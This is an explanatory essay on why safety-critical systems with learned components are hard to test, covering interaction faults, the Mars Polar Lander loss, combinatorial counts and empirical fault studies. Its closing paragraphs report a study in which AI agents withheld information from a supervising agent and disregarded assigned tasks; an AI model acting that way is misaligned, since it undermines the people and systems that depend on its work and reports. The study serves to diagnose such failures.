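# Software interfaces, interaction faults and the difficulty of testing black-box AI components in safety-critical systems

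## The argument and its terms

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people, destroy valuable property or damage the environment. Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems*, lists medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems as well-known examples. Many of these systems now depend heavily on software. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, writes that a car has over 100 million lines of software, compared with perhaps 15 to 20 million in a modern military aircraft. Engineers now train some of this software on data instead of writing it by hand, such as the part of a driver-assistance system that picks out pedestrians in a camera image.

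Engineers argue that systems of this kind are hard to test. Roughly, the more parts a system has, and the more channels through which those parts affect one another, the more ways it can fail that no single part explains, and testers cannot try them all. A trained part makes the untested cases harder to reason about, because nobody wrote down exactly what it should do and nobody can easily read how it does it. Several of the argument's terms have narrower meanings in engineering than in ordinary speech, so they need defining first.

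### Faults, errors, failures and interfaces

The usual vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. A *fault* is a defect, an *error* is the wrong internal state that the defect produces, and a *failure* is the wrong behaviour that someone outside the system sees. Suppose a cookbook lists 20 grams of salt instead of 2. The misprint is the fault, and it has no effect until somebody bakes from that page. The oversalted dough is the error. If the baker serves the loaf, the salty bread that the diners taste is the failure. If the baker tastes the dough and throws it away, there has been a fault and an error but no failure.

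The chain can continue from one component to the next. Avizienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as a fault for whatever depends on it. The salty loaf is a failure of the bakery and a fault in the café's sandwich.

A *fault mode* is a distinct way a component or system can go wrong. An oven, for example, can stay cold, run too hot, or reach the right temperature an hour late. People tend to think of faults as wrong values and forget about faults like the last one, where a correct value arrives at the wrong time.

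An *interface* is any channel through which one component affects another. Cables and function calls count, and so do timing, shared data and the physical world. A kettle and a fan heater have no cable running between them, but if they sit on the same kitchen circuit they have an interface. Switch on either one and everything works. Switch on both and the breaker trips, and the freezer on that circuit starts to thaw. That is an *interaction fault*: a fault that shows only when particular components or conditions come together. No amount of testing the kettle alone will find it. (Avizienis and colleagues use the same phrase for something else, namely any fault that reaches a system from outside while it is in use, such as an operator's wrong setting.)

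### Specifications, oracles and learned components

A *specification* defines which outputs are correct for which inputs. A shop's price list is a specification because it gives the right charge for each item. A *test oracle* is whatever determines whether a test's output is correct, like a customer who checks the receipt against the price list. Without the list, the customer can only judge whether the total looks about right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the same problem in software, where a human must judge the output if no automatic oracle exists.

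Price lists can also be wrong. If an item is listed at too high a price, a till that charges that price meets its specification but still overcharges the customer. Avizienis and colleagues call the mistake in the list a specification fault, and the spacecraft accident below involved one.

A *learned component* is a software component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. For example, engineers train a phone's photo app to find dogs by showing it many labelled pictures, rather than by writing rules for what a dog looks like. A *black box* is a component that people judge by its inputs and outputs because its internals are secret or nobody understands them. A neural network can be a black box even to its makers, who can inspect every number inside it but may still be unable to explain why it mistook a doormat for a dog.

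In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) applies the older chain to such a component. Even if no line of code is wrong, the trained model can have an insufficiency, perhaps caused by a gap in the training data, and this is the fault. Certain inputs, which Burton calls triggering conditions, expose it and produce a wrong output. That output becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing steps do not compensate for it and the system does something unsafe.

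### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates the difference between an interaction fault and a component failure, because arguably no component failed. NASA launched the spacecraft on 3 January 1999, and it reached Mars on 3 December. Contact ended on schedule just before the spacecraft entered the atmosphere and never resumed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board gave the probable cause as a premature shutdown of the descent engines.

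Each of the three landing legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. On contact the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two "on" readings in a row as touchdown. The trouble began at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, where the legs unfolded. The jolt of unfolding made the sensors give a brief false signal, with an average length of 5 to 33 milliseconds in ground tests. As JPL worked out, the sequence then ran as follows:

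1. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two readings, so the software set a "touchdown" flag for that leg. (A signal of 10 to 20 milliseconds might or might not do so, depending on when the readings fell.)
2. The signal died away, but the software had no instruction to clear the flag.
3. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the radar reading enabled the shutdown logic. The software checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position. By now the sensors were quiet, so they passed as healthy.
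4. A healthy sensor, a set flag and an enabled shutdown together met the condition for landing. The engines stopped, and the lander fell the rest of the way and hit the surface at about 20 metres per second.

In Leveson's view, no part failed. The noise from the legs was normal and expected, and the software behaved as its requirements specified.

The system-level requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the lander had descended to 12 metres, a figure the project later changed to 40. The specification that the programmers worked from omitted this requirement, so the software met its own specification but violated the system-level requirements. Leveson uses "failure" only for a component that does not meet its requirements. Avizienis and colleagues would count a failure whenever a system does not do what it is for, even if it meets its specification. Under either definition, more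 reliable sensors would not have saved the lander, because the sensors were already working as designed.

Engineers had tested the software with a simulated sensor stuck permanently "on", which it correctly ignored, but the fatal fault required a working sensor. In June 1998 the team also ran a full leg deployment with the touchdown code operating. This could have exposed the problem, but a wiring error blocked the sensor signals. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors now responded, but did not repeat the deployment. The fault was discovered during testing of the next lander in the programme, when a test engineer pressed a "touchdown" button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines cut out later in the run. The repair was a single line of code that cleared the flag.

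People also had the relevant knowledge, but it was split among them. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Programmers reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later without the engineer responsible for the sensors.

Nobody can be certain that this destroyed the spacecraft, because it sent no data during the descent. The board could not exclude other causes, though it saw "little doubt" about this one. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, is slightly more cautious and calls it the most likely scenario. Ground tests support this explanation. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of the next lander in a cold vacuum chamber, and each time at least one leg gave a signal long enough to trigger the shutdown. The fault was certainly in the software, even if something else destroyed the lander first.

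This happens in aircraft as well as spacecraft. Leveson also describes a planned test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. The weapons software substituted a better-placed missile whenever the chosen one had a poor line of fire. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, so the software launched a live one.

### An emergency-braking chain

The example from here on is a car's automatic emergency brake, simplified to six components. The lander had no learned component and would be awkward to use throughout a long argument.

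| Component | What it takes in | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector (learned) | Camera images | Positions of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, each with a confidence score |
| Radar | Radio reflections | Distance and closing speed of each reflecting object |
| Tracker | Output of the camera detector and the radar | One list of objects, followed from moment to moment |
| Planner | The tracker's list and the car's own speed | A braking request, or none |
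| Brake controller | Braking requests and wheel speeds | Pressure on the brakes |
| Runtime monitor | Radar readings and the planner's requests | A fallback command to the brake controller when a fixed safety condition is broken |

A dead radar would be a component failure, and a test of the radar would find it. An interaction fault could arise when a cyclist passes behind a lamp post. The camera detector loses the rider for a third of a second, which is within its permitted limits, and the cyclist's radar reflection merges with that of a parked van. The tracker deletes any object it has not received for a quarter of a second, so that stale objects do not pile up, and it starts a new record when the cyclist reappears. The planner waits for half a second of continuous record before it requests hard braking, so that the car does not brake hard for a drifting plastic bag. An engineer could defend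 each of these settings, but together they restart the half-second wait, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about seven metres.

The table omits some of the interfaces in the chain. For example, the output of the last component can alter the input of the first through the car's suspension. Braking tips the car's nose and camera down, so a pedestrian ahead appears higher in the image. A detector that estimates distance from height in the image will then place the pedestrian farther away, and the planner may ease off the brake.

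Engineers have traditionally dealt with complicated systems by taking them apart, analysing each piece and combining the results. According to Leveson, this works only if the pieces operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole. There must also be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions among them, and it must be enough to examine the interactions two at a time. The nodding camera violates the condition on feedback, and the lost cyclist violates the condition on pairs because the failure involves at least three components.

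### The premises

The full argument combines several literatures that developed mostly separately. The oldest discussed here is the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. As Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) summarise it in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Perrow held that some accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity (parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot easily follow) with tight coupling (a change in one part quickly changes others). They agree that these properties make systems prone to accidents, but not that the accidents are inevitable. In their view, Perrow considered only one remedy, adding backup parts, which itself adds complexity, and overlooked simpler, more loosely connected designs. Other strands come from software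 testers who study combinations of inputs, statisticians who ask how much testing can prove about very rare failures, and the recent field of machine-learning assurance, to which Burton belongs.

Put together, the argument has six premises.

1. The number of possible interactions in a system grows faster than the number of its components.
2. Many of the faults in real systems are interaction faults.
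3. Tests can cover only a small part of the possible interactions. Confidence in the rest therefore depends on some reason to generalise from the cases that testers tried to the cases they did not.
4. Learned components weaken the usual reasons for generalising, which are a specification to test against and a structure that engineers can read.
5. The failure rates that safety-critical systems must achieve are too low for anyone to demonstrate by running the system and counting failures.
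6. Three methods each fill part of the gap: formal verification (mathematical proof that a model of the system has some property for every input in a stated set), fault injection (deliberately introducing faults or errors to see how the system responds) and runtime monitoring (a component that watches another in operation and triggers a fallback).

The first three premises concern complex systems in general and do not depend on machine learning. If interactions almost never caused trouble, it would hardly matter how many went untested, so the argument needs premise 2 to establish that the growth in premise 1 is dangerous. Premise 4 introduces learning and is a claim about degree, since ordinary software also has incomplete specifications and code that nobody fully understands. Premise 5 rules out the obvious alternative of driving the car for long enough instead of relying on reasoning. Premise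 6 could be wrong in either direction, because the three methods might leave more of the gap open than their users suppose, or together they might close nearly all of it.

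## How possible interactions multiply as interfaces are added

Premise 1 is true of almost any system whose parts can affect one another freely, but how fast the number of possible interactions grows depends on what one counts. Some counts grow slowly enough for engineers to check every case, while others soon exceed what any test programme could cover.

### Pairs, groups, orderings and values

The simplest interactions to count are those between pairs of components. In a system of n components, each can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice (radar with tracker, then tracker with radar), so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The six-component braking chain has 15 pairs, and a system of twelve components has 66.

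The case of the lost cyclist involved at least three components, so counting pairs is not enough. Each of a system's n components can be either in or out of a group, which gives 2^n possible groups. One of these is empty and n contain a single component, leaving 2^n − n − 1 groups of two or more. The braking chain has 57 such groups and the twelve-component system has 4,083. Adding a component more than doubles the total, because every existing group can appear with or without it, and it also forms a new pair with each existing component.

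The order of events can matter too. If n events each happen once, they can happen in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 720 for six events and 479,001,600 for twelve. Most of these orders are usually impossible. For example, a tracker cannot process an image before the camera takes it. If two components each perform three steps in a fixed order, the six steps can interleave in only 20 ways.

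Even two events can create a hazard. Leveson describes one found in the analysis of a US missile-defence system, using a fictional system in place of the real one. A computer sends a "Fire Enable" command when it identifies a threat, and a "Fire Disable" command if the threat turns out to be friendly. The commands travel on different channels, so if the first is delayed long enough, it arrives after the second and the launch station remains enabled.

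Testers often count combinations of values, because a fault may need particular conditions as well as particular components. If a system has n parameters with v possible values each, there are C(n,t) = n!/(t!(n − t)!) ways to choose t of the parameters. Each choice allows v^t combinations of values, so the total is C(n,t) × v^t. For example, ten driving conditions, such as weather and road surface, with four settings each have 45 × 16 = 720 combinations of two values, 120 × 64 = 7,680 combinations of three, and 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations of all ten. A single test covers 45 of the 720 two-value combinations, which is why covering arrays can be much shorter than the full list.

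| Components | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of two or more | Orderings of one event each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 57 | 720 |
| 12 | 66 | 220 | 4,083 | 479,001,600 |
| 18 | 153 | 816 | 262,125 | about 6.4 × 10^15 |
| 28 | 378 | 3,276 | 268,435,427 | about 3.0 × 10^29 |

For n interfaces or parameters, the number of pairs grows polynomially, roughly as n², and the number of groups of three roughly as n³. The number of value combinations across t parameters, each with v possible values, also grows polynomially if t and v stay fixed. The total number of groups of all sizes grows exponentially, as 2^n, and so does the number of complete settings of all the parameters, v^n. The number of possible orderings, n!, grows faster still.

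People often call the growth "exponential" without saying what they are counting. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, write that the potential interactions among plugins (add-on programs) grow exponentially with the number of plugins. This is true of the sets of plugins that a website could install together, but not of pairs. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020), which concerns statistical models rather than software components, also calls the growth exponential, but the formula it gives, C(N,k), is polynomial in N for any fixed group size k.

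The difference matters if large groups rarely interact in ways that their smaller subgroups do not. *On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions* (2017) examined two real programs, the encryption library mbed TLS and the database SQLite. Most of the interactions involved two or three features. In SQLite's control flow, however, most involved four, because two features that cut across the whole program took part in every interaction. Two programs are a small sample, and an interaction is not necessarily a fault, but if harmful interactions follow the same pattern, the number of groups that matter grows more like the square or cube of n than like 2^n.

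### Counting the learned models in Apollo

Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, shows how much the exponential count depends on what one calls a component. Kästner and colleagues report that it combines 18 learned models, which would give 153 pairs and 262,125 groups. But the study they cite, *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2020), counted 28 in version 5.0. The smaller figure may come from the study's diagram, in which one box can represent several models. With 28 models, there are about two and a half times as many pairs and a thousand times as many groups.

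Many of the 28 models never run together. For example, developers choose one of Apollo's four camera models for detecting obstacles in a configuration file. Leaving out groups that contain more than one of these four reduces the number of possible groups from 268 million to about 84 million, although it removes only 6 of the 378 pairs. Developers make a similar choice for lane detection, and Apollo selects one of three traffic-light models based on the shape of the light.

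The models that do run together are connected in several ways. One model finds the traffic lights in an image and passes their positions to another, which identifies the colour. Lane-detection models help calibrate the camera, and that calibration corrects the positions of obstacles found by a different model. The models that predict where other vehicles will go use information about both obstacles and lanes. Ordinary code runs between many of these steps. For example, it discards boxes with impossible dimensions and can reuse a traffic light's most recent colour if the model briefly fails to recognise it. Apollo has changed since then, but *Moving Forward* (2024) describes version 9.0 as still modular, with separate learned models for obstacles, lanes and traffic lights.

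### Opportunities for faults

These numbers count the groups of components that could interact badly, not actual faults. Any such group may work correctly, and the formulas don't give the probability that it will fail. If one pair in a thousand contained a fault, a system with 66 pairs would have 0.066 pair faults on average. The fraction of pairs with faults could also fall as the system grows, for example because each new component communicates with only two or three others.

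Counting groups also counts the same fault many times. Suppose the radar reports distances in metres and the tracker reads them as feet. In the braking chain, 16 of the 57 groups contain both components, so this one mistake makes 16 groups faulty, and correcting it repairs them all. But a single pair can contain several faults, so the number of faults can exceed the number of pairs. For example, the radar and tracker might also record different times for the same reading.

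### What the architecture rules out

The main objection to premise 1 is that real systems do not let every component affect every other. Engineers choose which parts can communicate, and a good architecture can make the number of interfaces grow only linearly with the number of components. The table compares four designs. In the layered design, each layer has three components, and each component has an interface with all three in the next layer. The partitioned design divides the components into sealed sections of four. Components communicate freely within each section, and a single permitted channel connects neighbouring sections. In the hub design, one component is the hub and the others communicate only through it.

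| Design | Interfaces with 12 components | Interfaces with 24 components |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 66 | 276 |
| Layered | 27 | 63 |
| Partitioned | 20 | 41 |
| Hub | 11 | 23 |

Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of interfaces in the fully connected design, but only about doubles it in the others. The braking chain is far from fully connected, since its table of inputs and outputs describes only 7 of the 15 possible pairs of components.

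Fewer interfaces do not always mean fewer possible interactions, because the arrangement of the interfaces also matters. Twelve components in a single line have 11 interfaces, the same as the hub design. If an interaction needs a group of two or more components that are linked without going through an outsider, the line has 66 possible groups, one for each unbroken stretch. The hub design has 2,047, because any such group that includes the hub qualifies. The hub design lets engineers concentrate their checking on one component, but a fault there can reach all the others.

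Partitioning limits interactions more directly. Aircraft makers traditionally gave the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separate computers, so a fault in one had few ways to reach another. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) explains how to keep much of that protection when functions share a computer. Partitioning in space stops one program from changing another's code or private data, or commanding the other's devices. The processor typically checks every memory access against a table of permitted addresses. Partitioning in time stops one program from taking or delaying another's share of the processor and other shared resources.

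In Rushby's ideal, software in one partition does not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. If a computer achieves this, engineers can test a program with the other partitions empty and expect the same behaviour when they are full. Splitting twelve components into three isolated partitions of four leaves 33 groups to consider within the partitions, instead of 4,083 overall. But as Rushby notes, the programs usually have to exchange some data. Engineers still need to test these permitted exchanges with the programs running together.

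*Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Vogelsang and Fuhrmann, 2017) examined the driving-dynamics and driver-assistance software of a future BMW. The software's 94 features could have at most 94 × 93 = 8,742 dependencies, counting each direction separately. The study found 1,451, or about 17%. Yet only 9 features were completely independent of the rest, and one feature influenced 53 others.

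When the researchers showed four BMW experts a sample of these dependencies from their own areas, the experts had been unaware of 58% of them, though they could usually find a sensible explanation after looking. The design was already at a late stage and had been through several reviews. This example shows that an architecture can exclude most of the possible connections and still leave more than its engineers can keep track of, but one system at one moment cannot show how quickly dependencies accumulate as features are added.

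### Channels missing from the diagram

The BMW count left out connections between features that only shared an internal function and between features that affected each other through the car's surroundings. The reply to the architectural objection is that such connections are also interfaces, even though the diagram doesn't show them.

Kästner and colleagues give an example from the blogging software WordPress. One plugin replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a weather report. Another replaces the characters ":]" with a smiling face. Each works when installed alone. If the smiley plugin runs first on a page with both, it converts the end of the weather tag into a face, and the weather plugin no longer recognises what remains. The plugins never call each other, but they edit the same text. Anyone who knew about both could fix the problem by running the weather plugin first, but the developer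 of one may never have heard of the other.

Programs can affect each other through timing even when they share no data. Modern processors often have several cores, which run programs at the same time but share memory and internal connections. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (FAA, 2024), warns that a program can take much longer when others are running on neighbouring cores. A safety-critical program might then miss its deadline even though every calculation is correct. Competition for the internal connections can also change the order in which requests take effect. The FAA calls the properties that allow this interference "interference channels" and expects applicants to find them and check that their countermeasures work. This is still hard, and *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026) describes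 multi-core chips as a challenge for the most critical aerospace uses.

A shared resource can undo the reduction in possible interactions shown in the table above. If the twelve components of the hub design run on one processor with a common memory, all 66 pairs again have a possible channel. Shared information can have a similar effect. Apollo uses its detailed road map to locate traffic lights, to remove buildings from laser scans and to predict what vehicles will do at junctions. Peng and colleagues warn that the map may be a single point of failure, since an outdated one could cause errors in several models at once.

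Physical channels are the hardest to list. In the smart home that Kästner and colleagues describe, separate devices control a heater, a ceiling fan and the windows. Warm air from the heater can pass the fan and leave through an open window, so each device changes the temperature that the others respond to. Specifying the heater's effect alone would require a model of the house's airflow and layout. Kästner and colleagues quote the software engineer Michael Jackson: "the physical world has no compositionality." He means that engineers cannot work out how the whole will behave by combining descriptions of its parts. Kuhn (2019) notes in *Interaction Explosion* that systems in the physical world face vastly more variables than traditional computer systems, and control few of them.

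Aircraft functions that run on separate computers can still affect each other through the aircraft's motion. In the traditional arrangement that Rushby describes, the automatic throttle controlled engine thrust to hold speed, and the autopilot controlled the pitch of the nose to hold the flight path. Changing either thrust or pitch affects both speed and flight path, so without coordination each system kept disturbing what the other was trying to control, especially in turbulence. Rushby saw this as an argument for integrating the functions more closely, because the separation that contained computer faults had also produced poor control and complicated modes that confused pilots.

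Hidden channels do not bring back the full exponential count, because many of them are harmless and engineers can limit others. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most plugins work well together and that imperfect divisions of a system usually work in practice. They also describe designs that resolve unpredicted conflicts. For example, if cruise control, emergency braking and the map each give a speed, the car can always use the lowest. This rule is sensible, but one false report of an obstacle can then slow the car on a fast road.

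### Simplicity and its price

Leveson recommends removing complexity wherever possible. For the command and control of nuclear weapons, she would strip systems to their basics and use simple hardware instead of software where engineers can check the hardware more thoroughly. She would exclude AI from these systems altogether because she thinks nobody can provide enough assurance that it will behave safely. Her model is the older protection against accidental detonation, which relied on isolation and simple mechanical devices. Several accidents involved nuclear weapons over the decades, but none of the weapons detonated.

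She does not think that simplicity can solve the whole problem. One way to prevent interaction accidents, she writes, is to simplify a system until it may no longer achieve its purpose, but that would sacrifice more than leaders are willing to give up. The other is to simplify as far as feasible and develop better methods for analysing what remains. She considers the second more realistic and has followed it in her own research. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) explains that complicated, tightly coupled designs exist because they often allow greater functionality and efficiency. It adds that engineers can limit harm without predicting every cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats.

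Johnson and Butler (1991), in *Design for Validation*, make a similar trade-off at the design stage. They would reject a high-performing design that needs hundreds of separate measurements to establish its reliability, and choose a less capable one that engineers can analyse. Their example is an experimental version of the F-16 fighter with three control channels that ran without a common clock. Its developers thought synchronised channels would be more vulnerable to a single lightning strike. In flight tests, many of the anomalies came from unexpected interactions between the unsynchronised channels and the software that managed the backups.

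How much capability this removes depends on the system. Leveson argues that AI is almost never needed for nuclear weapons, so leaving it out would remove little capability. Removing the learned camera detector from the braking chain would reduce its possible groups from 57 to 26 and eliminate the part that is hardest to assure. The radar would still work, but the car could no longer recognise a pedestrian. The emergency brake would therefore miss some people, and a fair comparison has to weigh the resulting deaths and injuries against those the detector's mistakes would cause.

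## How many real faults lie at interfaces

Published counts support a weaker claim than premise 2, which says that many of the faults in real systems are interaction faults. In the best-known older studies, between two-fifths and two-thirds of the faults involved an interface, but those studies counted any mistake about something outside the faulty piece of code. That includes an ordinary wrong call to a subroutine, which often shows up every time the code runs. Only one of the studies gives enough detail to identify the faults that appear only when particular parts or conditions combine, and these make up roughly a sixth of its total.

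### The older counts

Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, studied a program of about 90,000 lines for planning satellite missions. Programmers filled in a form for each change they made between August 1977 and May 1980. The researchers sorted the faults into five classes: initial values, control (the path the program takes), data, computation and interfaces. An interface fault involved something that a module used but that existed outside it. A module here is a single named routine, usually no more than 200 lines long. Examples of interface faults are a missing argument in a subroutine call and a wrong declaration of a shared block of data. Some of the 215 faults fitted more than one class, so there were 222 classifications. Interfaces were the largest class, with 87 classifications (39%), followed by computation with 19%.

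Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist later obtained a much higher figure for a large real-time system, which must respond within set times. They published the study as *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* and updated it in 1987. *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) gives the figure as 68%.

Perry and Stieg's own study covered one release of an AT&T system of over a million lines. After the release, they sent a questionnaire to the people who had dealt with each problem report. For design and coding faults, respondents chose the best fit from 22 fault types. Perry and Stieg classified 16 of these types as interface faults, using the same definition as Basili and Perricone. Those 16 types accounted for 49% of the design and coding faults.

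| Study | System | What the percentage is a share of | Interface faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | Satellite planning program, 90,000 lines | Classified faults, from coding into maintenance | 39% |
| Perry and Evangelist | Large real-time system | All faults studied | 68% |
| Perry and Stieg | Real-time system, over a million lines | Design and coding faults reported during the testing phases of one release | 49% |

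These percentages are not evidence of a trend over time or with system size, because their denominators differ. Design and coding faults made up only 28.8% of the reports in Perry and Stieg's survey. The rest included duplicates, false alarms, faulty requirements and problems with the test laboratory. Interface faults were about 14% of all reports in the survey, less than the 19% caused by the test laboratory.

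Sorting the faults also took judgement, and Basili and Perricone warn that another analyst might have classified theirs differently. About a third of Perry and Stieg's questionnaires never came back, and nobody could check the answers, which described repairs made one to nine months earlier. Perry had a stake in the result because he was developing a tool for managing interfaces, and one aim of the research was to show that such tools matter.

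Perry and Stieg call their own division rough. They counted every type as an interface fault except six, so the 49% includes mistakes in handling errors, allocating resources and designing data structures. Without these and a few similar types, the share falls to about 41%. The types closest to interaction faults are a much smaller group:

- unexpected dependencies on other parts of the system (8.0%)
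- unexpected dependencies on work under way in other releases (4.4%)
- race conditions, where the result depends on which of two processes reaches shared data first (4.3%)
- unknowing involvement of other parts of the system (0.7%).

Together they make up about 17% of the design and coding faults. Someone else might add or remove a type, but only a very broad definition of an interface fault would bring the share close to half.

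Some of these faults were easy to find but slow to fix. People could reproduce 78% of the unexpected dependencies at will, compared with only 12% of the race conditions. But about 38% of the unexpected dependencies took more than five days to fix, compared with 22% of all design and coding faults. This is why the share of interface faults rises from 49% to 56% when Perry and Stieg weight each fault by its repair time.

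### Where the repairs go

Repairs usually stay within one component, whereas one might expect them to spread across several if most interface faults were interaction faults. Basili and Perricone found that programmers corrected 155 of 174 distinct mistakes, or 89%, by changing a single module. They took this as a sign that the modules depended little on one another.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2016), in *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes*, found something similar in a far larger system, a safety-critical NASA mission whose software had 21 main components and millions of lines of code. Of the 2,500 problem reports they analysed, collected over ten years, engineers resolved 82% by changing only the component that had failed, 15% by changing both that component and others, and 3% by changing only other components.

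However, where a fault is repaired doesn't reliably show what kind of fault it is. If the tracker in the braking chain reads the radar's metres as feet, an engineer can correct the mismatch by changing the tracker alone. The Mars Polar Lander's fault occurred only through a combination of a sensor, a flag and a radar reading, yet the repair was one line of code. The 82% figure is therefore compatible with many interaction faults, although it doesn't show that there were many.

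In the NASA data, coding faults, requirements faults and data problems accounted for 82% to 86% of the reports in each release, which leaves at most 18% for integration faults and everything else. A wrong call to another component could count as a coding fault in the NASA scheme and an interface fault in the older studies, so the results conflict less than they appear to.

Only 3% of the reports came from software already in orbit. Integration faults made up a larger share of these reports than of those from development and testing, as one would expect if ground tests miss combinations that arise in use. But the shares of coding and design faults were also larger, and coding faults caused 53% of the reports from orbit.

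Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined how such faults arise, using faults discovered during integration and system testing of the software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz compared the safety-related faults, which could have had significant or catastrophic effects, with the others. Voyager had 87 safety-related faults and Galileo had 122. On each spacecraft, about half of these were behavioural faults, where the software performed a required function incorrectly. Interface faults therefore made up at most about half, and probably less, because Lutz counted omitted operations and wrong limits separately.

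The safety-related interface faults came overwhelmingly from misunderstandings between teams rather than within them, often between programmers and systems engineers. The most common underlying problem was that people had not properly identified or understood the interface. Similarly, 80% of the faults that Perry and Stieg's respondents blamed on missing or incomplete requirements were interface faults.

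A team that misunderstands what another team's component sends will probably build the same misunderstanding into its tests, so its own component will pass despite the fault. Lutz therefore recommends more informal communication between teams, as well as formal specifications that can describe the timing of interactions between computers.

### Do faults increase with the number of interfaces?

Even a very large share of interface faults would not show that faults increase faster than the number of components. Suppose each new component brings three faults of its own and two at its interfaces. Interface faults are then 40% of the total whether the system has ten components or a thousand, and the total grows in proportion to the number of components. If interface faults grew faster than that, their share would be higher in larger systems. Testing this would require defining interface faults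 and collecting data the same way across systems of many sizes, which none of the studies above did.

Research on coupling, the extent to which parts of a program depend on one another, is more relevant here. In *Predicting Defects Using Network Analysis on Dependency Graphs* (2008), Thomas Zimmermann and Nachiappan Nagappan mapped the dependencies among the program files of Windows Server 2003. They used measures of each file's position in this network, such as how many other files it was linked to, to predict which files would have defects. The share of defective files that their models identified was 10 percentage points higher than the share identified by models based on code complexity. The network measures also identified 60% of the files that Windows developers considered critical, twice as many as the complexity measures did.

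The advantage may not carry over to practical use. Rahul Premraj and Kim Herzig repeated the study in 2011 on three open-source Java programs. Network measures predicted defects better than ordinary code measures when the researchers trained and tested their models on random samples from the same release. The network measures offered no advantage when the models predicted defects in a later release or a different program.

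If each additional dependency adds about the same number of expected faults, interface faults grow in proportion to the number of dependencies. In a fully connected system, they would grow roughly with the square of the number of components, but in a hub or layered design they would grow only linearly. Even this is an extrapolation, and none of these findings support exponential growth in actual faults. The Windows study compared files within one system and did not follow the fault count as the system grew. Heavily connected files also tend to be long and frequently changed, which could itself cause defects.

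In an older study, Basili and Perricone found 16.0 faults per thousand lines in modules of up to 50 executable lines, but only 6.4 in modules of more than 200. They thought the most plausible explanation was that interface faults were spread evenly across modules regardless of length, so short modules had more of them per line. If so, dividing a program into more modules adds interface faults roughly in proportion to the number of modules. But only three modules had more than 200 executable lines, and they also suggested that programmers took more care over the long modules or had not yet found all the faults in them.

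### Driving software, language models and agents

In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), Joshua Garcia and colleagues examined 16,851 code changes in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, and analysed 499 bugs. Misuse of an interface was one of the 13 root causes they identified, but incorrect algorithms and incorrect configuration were the most common. The boundary between interface faults and other faults is blurred here too. If a configuration file gives the wrong height for a camera, the car will misjudge where pedestrians are even if every component runs correctly.

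Bug counts can also miss interaction faults because nobody has looked for them. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems*, examined Rasa, a program that companies use to build customer-service chatbots. Rasa offers 29 components, 15 of which contain learned models. The researchers identified 230 interactions involving at least one learned component and found that Rasa's tests covered few of them.

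Interactions in Rasa are hard to test partly because its components exchange data through fields in a shared message, so one component can depend on another without ever calling it. Developers also choose which components to include and set hundreds of parameters, so a test of one chatbot may reveal little about the next. The study counts interactions but not how many of them contain bugs. If tests rarely exercise these interactions, though, a low number of recorded interaction faults is weak evidence that few exist.

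Applications built around large language models also have interface faults. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (2025), Yuchen Shao and colleagues studied 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a search through stored documents. They identified 18 kinds of integration defect, such as sending the model more text than it can accept, and found more than three of these kinds in 77% of the applications. This figure is not comparable with the 39% or 49% above, because it is a share of applications and the researchers set out to find integration defects, so it doesn't show how common other defects were.

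An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as querying a database. When developers divide a task among several agents, the messages between them become interfaces, and these messages are often ordinary prose with no fixed format. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues drew up a list of 14 failure modes from about 150 records of agents at work, then used the list to label more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems.

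About a third of the labelled failures involved misalignment between agents, for example when one agent withheld information or ignored what another had told it. In one case, an agent with access to a phone application had information that the username had to be a phone number. It did not pass this on to the supervising agent, which did not ask for it. The login failed repeatedly until the supervisor stopped trying. A larger group concerned the design of the system, and included cases where agents disregarded their assigned task or did not recognise when to stop. The rest involved poor checking of the results.

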